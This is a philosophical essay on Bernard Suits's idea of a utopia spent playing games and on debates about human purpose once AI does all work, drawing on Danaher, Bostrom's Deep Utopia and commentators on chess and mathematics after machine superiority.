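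He also thinks that living with scarcity has shaped people's tastes. People who compete for jobs and partners may enjoy defeating an opponent, but utopians might find this brutish. Suits predicted that utopians would look back on today's game designers with "indulgent condescension". Yorke compares designing games for them to a cave-dweller trying to design games for modern people. He concludes that nobody can judge a life of such games to be ideal, because nobody knows what it would be like, and that people can have no duty to design games they are unable to design.

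John Danaher, a philosopher who writes about technology and the future of work, replies to Yorke on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. He accepts that a vision of utopia must be intelligible to persuade anyone, but thinks Yorke rules out too much. Boxing need not do lasting harm if medicine can repair every injury. Bluffing in Diplomacy isn't lying, because lying requires a setting in which people expect the truth. A game that becomes boring once solved can still be entertaining until then, and utopians could have an endless series of such games. It also doesn't matter much if a machine can solve a game, as long as human players can't follow or remember the solution.

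Yorke also argues that a world with no instrumental activity at all would make sense only to beings very unlike humans. Danaher answers that Suits probably meant a world with much less instrumental activity, in which people no longer have to work for food and shelter but still want friends and status. That world is easier to imagine, because very rich people already live in something like it. But it may not be stable. Danaher suspects that people would start to treat new wants as needs, and might pursue status as urgently as they once pursued food.

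Danaher's replies about particular games are convincing. People still enjoy chess even though computers play it far better. He also says that he had always taken Suits's utopia to consist largely of familiar activities done for fun. This seems the best way to defend it, since people already know what it is like to build a house or investigate a scientific problem. This defense requires giving up Suits's view that such activities would not be enough, but Suits gave little reason for it.

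Yorke could also reply that familiar games would not keep immortal people interested. Rust (2024), in *The intelligibility and adequacy of late-stage utopian games*, answers with what Suits called open games, which have no goal that ends the game. Examples are make-believe and hacky sack, in which a group tries to keep a small bag in the air. Rust argues that people can understand what utopians would be doing because they already play open games, and he thinks such games could sustain even an immortal community. Steffen Borge, another critic of Suits, doubts that they would capture anyone's imagination. This dispute is hard to settle because nobody has been immortal. But it concerns only people who live forever, since a life of ordinary length is probably too short to exhaust carpentry, let alone science.

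In later work Yorke is more sympathetic to Suits's call to design new games. Yorke (2018), in *Bernard Suits on capacities*, proposes that games can bring out human abilities that nothing else in life calls for, as chess brings out skill at checkmating. If people ought to develop their abilities, they have a reason to design games that help them do it. Jon Pike objects to Suits's claim that rules generate skills, pointing out that no set of rules would enable people to fly unaided. Yorke replies that games need only develop abilities that people already have. On Yorke's account, designers don't have to guess what utopians will enjoy, because they can test their games on people now.

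## What does the argument say about life after AI takes over all work?

Suits imagined his machines to make a point about value, but John Danaher thinks people may soon have to live with something like them. Danaher (2019) argues in *Automation and Utopia* that automation is making human activity less relevant to human well-being, and that people should welcome this if they can find a good way to live with it. He thinks the best way may be to live much as Suits's utopians do.

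### Giving up work for games

Danaher uses "work" to mean anything people do for pay, which is narrower than Suits's sense. In a related chapter, *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019), he accepts that many people like their jobs but objects to the system those jobs belong to, in which employers have arbitrary power over their staff, jobs are becoming less secure, pay is very unequal, and people spend much of their free time keeping themselves employable. Taking a job usually makes sense for each person, but when everyone does, most people end up worse off. Technology makes this worse, for example by making it easier to watch employees.

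Danaher admits that these could be reasons to reform work instead of abolishing it, so his case depends on showing that people could live better without jobs. He runs into a paradox here, because machines good enough to replace people in dull jobs would probably also replace them in science and in helping the poor, which give many people a sense of purpose. Even machines that only assisted might make success so easy that people could take little credit for it.

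Danaher considers two responses. In a cyborg utopia, people would merge with technology to keep up with the machines. He had defended this idea before but came to doubt it, because the technology might not arrive in time, and if it did, the enhanced people would be employable again and might return to work. In a virtual utopia, people would leave production, discovery and the relief of suffering to machines, and spend their time on family, friends and games. The word "virtual" is a little misleading, because these activities can be physical. Making a table by hand would count, since nobody would need handmade tables.

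Danaher adopts Suits's definition of a game but adds that a game must be trivial, meaning that it serves no higher purpose and the players know this. He does this so that religion, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls a game, and pointless office jobs, which employees need in order to live, don't count as games. The requirement would also exclude the case of Lovegold, Suits's businessman who keeps a rival in business for the fun of competing, because his profits matter outside the game. It makes little difference in a post-instrumental world, where nobody's efforts are needed for anything.

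Danaher's best argument that trivial pursuits can be good is about craft. A master furniture maker or chess player becomes absorbed in performing well, and the need to earn money can get in the way, as when a craftsman has to lower his standards to compete with mass production. Danaher also relies on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's view that virtues make sense only within particular activities, so someone can be a courageous soldier or footballer, but not just courageous. If so, the virtues people develop in games are as real as any others. This seems right, although customers can give craftsmen a reason to work well as well as a temptation to cut corners, because they need furniture that works.

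Danaher gives two further arguments. Hannah Arendt ranked spontaneous action among other people above the labour of staying alive. Danaher thinks games would leave more room for such action, though he admits that this will persuade only people who accept her ranking. He also defends idleness, arguing that people who don't have to please employers or clients are freer to live as they choose.

The obvious objection is that people would lose the chance to do anything useful, which Hurka counted as a real loss. Danaher replies that there are many human goods and no clear way to rank lives that combine them differently. He adds that people may have a duty to step aside. If self-driving cars are safer, it would be wrong to insist on driving, and the same could become true of medicine. That is a good reason to let machines take over, but it doesn't show that people would lose nothing. Danaher also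 appeals to Suits's thought that people who only play games must already have overcome want and suffering, which is about as good as a world can get. But the machines would deserve the credit for that, so it isn't a reason to praise the games.

Some critics fear that people without work would become isolated. Danaher begins with the *hikikomori*, the roughly half a million young Japanese who have shut themselves away at home, but he doesn't recommend their way of life. He thinks work keeps people from their families more than leisure does. He expects people to go on competing for status, but this doesn't worry him much, because removing economic pressure would still be an improvement.

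The history of leisured societies is less encouraging about status. Brennan (2026), in *Blahtopias*, quotes Clara Collier's account of Versailles under Louis XIV, where courtiers had the best entertainment in Europe. One of them, Saint-Simon, spent most of his life disputing matters such as who could use a heraldic emblem or wear a certain hat in front of dukes. Versailles is an imperfect model for Danaher's utopia because it had a king who handed out honours, but it shows that people can take trivial contests very seriously without enjoying them much.

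### Losing more than a job

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for his work on the dangers of AI, considers a more extreme case in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a "solved world" in which people have built superintelligent AI safely, used it well, and can change human nature as they like. The term "post-instrumental" is his. Much of the book consists of lectures by a fictional Bostrom to students, and Bostrom tries out many answers without settling on one.

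Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains Bostrom's distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. Shallow redundancy means that nobody needs human labour. Bostrom thinks people could cope with this by developing a culture of leisure, in which education prepared them for hobbies, art and conversation instead of jobs. Deep redundancy means that most leisure activities lose their point as well. Someone who loses her job today can still run to get fit or study to learn a language. In the world Bostrom describes, tiny robots could train her muscles while she slept and AI could edit the language into her brain.

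A solved world would not satisfy every desire. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom points out that two billionaires can't both own the world's longest yacht, however rich the world becomes. But neither could get a longer yacht by working, because AI would do every job better and more cheaply. Human effort can therefore become useless while some things remain scarce, so Bostrom's account avoids the contradiction that Erspamer and Ridge found in Suits's utopia.

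Bostrom's world also changes what games are for. Suits thought utopians would need them to avoid going mad from boredom. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that people who could alter their own brains would not have to be bored. They could give themselves bliss at will, and even the feeling that life was deeply meaningful. Alexander thinks the real worry is that such feelings would be a kind of cheating. If that is right, utopians would play games to feel satisfied about something they had actually done.

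### Where purpose could come from

In the interview, Bostrom starts with the simplest good, pleasure, and adds others to it. He suspects that pleasure may be the most important of them, and that people who look down on it might change their minds if they tried the kinds a solved world could offer. He then adds "experience texture", his term for taking pleasure in something worth attending to, such as beauty or truth. A person could have both while lying still, so he next looks for something for people to do.

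Bostrom says people could create artificial purpose through games, as golfers do when they decide to get a ball into eighteen holes using clubs rather than an easier method. Utopians could set themselves equally arbitrary goals. Each goal would have to include limits on how to reach it, since otherwise they could ask an AI to do it.

Bostrom includes the rules in the golfer's goal, so his "goal" is close to Suits's lusory goal. An AI can put a ball in a hole, but it can't make it true that the golfer did so with her own club. Artificial purpose, unlike most purposes, is therefore safe from automation.

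Suits thinks games are all that remains in utopia. Bostrom treats them as one resource among several and thinks people could live pleasantly without them. He also expects people in utopia to appreciate art more than anyone can now, whereas Suits removed art from his. Some of the pleasures Bostrom describes involve no striving. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he suggests that a cup of tea on someone's 200th birthday may be worth as much as one a century earlier.

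Bostrom accepts that artificial purposes may strike some people as fake, because the golfer doesn't need the ball to be in the hole. He therefore looks for purposes that people don't make up for themselves. If a woman wants her friend to be happy, and the friend wants her to do a particular thing without help, she has a reason to do it herself, however capable machines become. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, gives the example of a wedding speech. An AI might write an excellent one, but the couple may be disappointed if their friend put no thought into it. Traditions can also give people such reasons, since a community that sent robots to perform its rituals might not be continuing them.

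Purposes like these are less arbitrary than a golfer's. A golfer who gets tired of golf can stop, and her goal disappears. If a friend gets tired of writing the speech, the couple still expects it, so her purpose doesn't depend only on what she wants, though it does depend on what somebody happens to want.

The speech also seems to show that Suits was wrong to think games are the only worthwhile activity in utopia that takes effort. The friend turns down a more efficient means, as a player would, but she does so because the couple want her own words. She doesn't accept the restriction just to have some writing to do, so she lacks the lusory attitude and isn't playing a game. Suits could reply that a world where somebody needs a speech is not completely post-instrumental. That is true, but in a world without such needs, people would no longer want anything from each other, which is hard to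 see as an ideal.

Bostrom suggests that people could give a friend a purpose by making their own happiness depend on what the friend does, which a review in Arena Magazine calls the "gift of purpose". In Alexander's version, one person promises to be sad unless another climbs Everest. Alexander finds this gimmicky, and the climber could reasonably ask her friend to cheer up instead. He thinks a sporting contest that a whole community cares about, such as the World Cup, is a more natural case. The players face obstacles set by the game and have a reason to care about the result because other people do.

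Everything that depends on other people could weaken if people came to prefer the company of AI. They would have fewer reasons to want speeches from one another, for example. Bostrom raises this problem himself and expects some artificial companions to be very attractive. He isn't sure whether the usual dislike of the idea is wisdom or just the prejudice of an older generation.

He also hopes that people would discover what he calls "quiet values", such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. He compares these values to stars, which are invisible in daylight, and thinks people would notice them once they no longer had to deal with poverty and disease. The idea is appealing, but it assumes that such values exist.

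### If help is only a wish away

An obstacle may not seem real if a machine will remove it on request. Alexander answers that people can already hire a helicopter to the top of Everest, and everyone understands that this wouldn't count as climbing it. This answer works for most games.

It works less well when the danger is part of the attraction. A climber who could wish herself home from a crevasse would not be risking her life. Bostrom briefly mentions places where utopia is suspended and nobody can call for help, and Alexander likes this idea more than anything else in the book. But he also recognizes that a climber dying in a crevasse may change her mind, and somebody has to decide beforehand whether the rescuers should listen to her.

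Alexander is less sure that sport would survive perfect knowledge. If a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter could lift after a given amount of training, a championship would only test who had never missed a session. People might also design or buy their bodies, and the winners could then be whoever had the best body or the best lawyers. Rules could deal with some of this, as they do for engines in motor racing. And not everyone needs an uncertain result, since plenty of people run marathons knowing they won't win. But a predictable contest would be dull to watch, and that matters if spectators' interest is what makes winning more than an artificial purpose.

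The economist Robin Hanson objects more broadly, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that Bostrom asks what would satisfy people with the values of present-day Western academics. Someone from an earlier civilisation might have cared more about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, and Hanson expects future values to be even stranger. He also thinks it unlikely that beings like present-day humans would stay rich, peaceful and in control for long. These are good reasons not to treat *Deep Utopia* as a forecast. They matter less if the book is read as a guide for people deciding now what future to aim for, because those people can only decide by the values they have.

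Not everyone thinks a life needs a purpose. The blog Bayesian Investor (2024) complains that Bostrom only briefly mentions Eastern cultures that discourage attachment to purpose, even though they may offer a better answer than his main ones. People raised in such a culture might find a solved world much less troubling than Suits's restless utopians do.

Hammerton is more sympathetic to the book. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value, which redundant people could not do. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good, which utopians could do better than anyone. He also suggests that pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these things against each other, so readers can't tell whether the exchange would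 be worth it. Bostrom's discussion of games has the same gap. He makes a good case that life in a solved world need not be empty, but he doesn't show that it would be better than a life in which people are needed.

### What chess and mathematics can show

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says people could struggle to find purpose even if AI goes well. He thinks people don't have to be the best at something to find purpose in it, and can live for stories and projects they love. But they would have to stop basing their self-worth on their economic value, and he admits that society might handle the change badly.

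His point about being the best is true, but it doesn't address the main worry, which is that people in a post-instrumental condition would no longer be needed. Patients today need their nurses even if those nurses aren't the best in the world.

Charles Burke (2026) raises this worry in *What if Everything Goes Right?*, an article in a student magazine. He reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has pointed to sport, meditation and the arts as things people enjoy even though they are not useful, and that Bill Gates expects people to reserve some activities for themselves. Burke replies that leisure does not make up for being redundant. He cites the psychologists Morris Rosenberg and Claire McCullough, who thought a sense of mattering includes feeling that others depend on you.

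David Chapman is more hopeful in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* (2026). He argues that only a minority of people find their work meaningful. Many others enjoy their coworkers' company but not the tasks, and he thinks something like village life could give them company without the work. He may be right about tedious jobs, but a tedious job can still support a family, and the person doing it may be proud of that.

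Chess is the usual evidence that an activity can survive once machines do it better. Burke recounts that the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and that people still play chess widely. In Suits's terms, computers became a much more efficient means of choosing moves, and the rules of competition excluded them. Players now suspect one another of secretly using them. Chess survived the change because nobody had needed the moves for any purpose outside the game.

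Burke notes that top chess players now have to study computer moves closely, and he describes professional chess as largely the art of imitating a machine. A player who valued working out an opening for herself has lost something, even if the game is as popular as ever.

Mathematics is different because it has a product that people want. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Burke reports that this threw mathematicians into crisis. He fears that great mathematicians will end up as entertainers, with human intelligence reduced to "a parlor trick". If mathematicians had cared only about the result, they should have been delighted, and if they had cared only about the pleasure of working on the problem, they could have set the solution aside and carried on, as Suits's Seeker does. Their reaction suggests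 that many of them also wanted to discover something nobody knew. Treating mathematics as a game would preserve the work but not the chance to make such a discovery. Some of the distress may have been about careers and funding, though, so it isn't clear how much was about purpose.

Neither case tests a life made up entirely of games. Most chess players have jobs, families and other people who depend on them, and they may enjoy chess partly because it is a rest from those demands. Mathematicians lost part of what made their work valuable but still lived in a world where people work for a living. Trials of a basic income, a regular unconditional payment, come a little closer. Danaher cites them as evidence that people who get money without working don't become idle, and often use their freedom to improve themselves and help their families. But the people in those trials could still take jobs,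 and their families still needed them.
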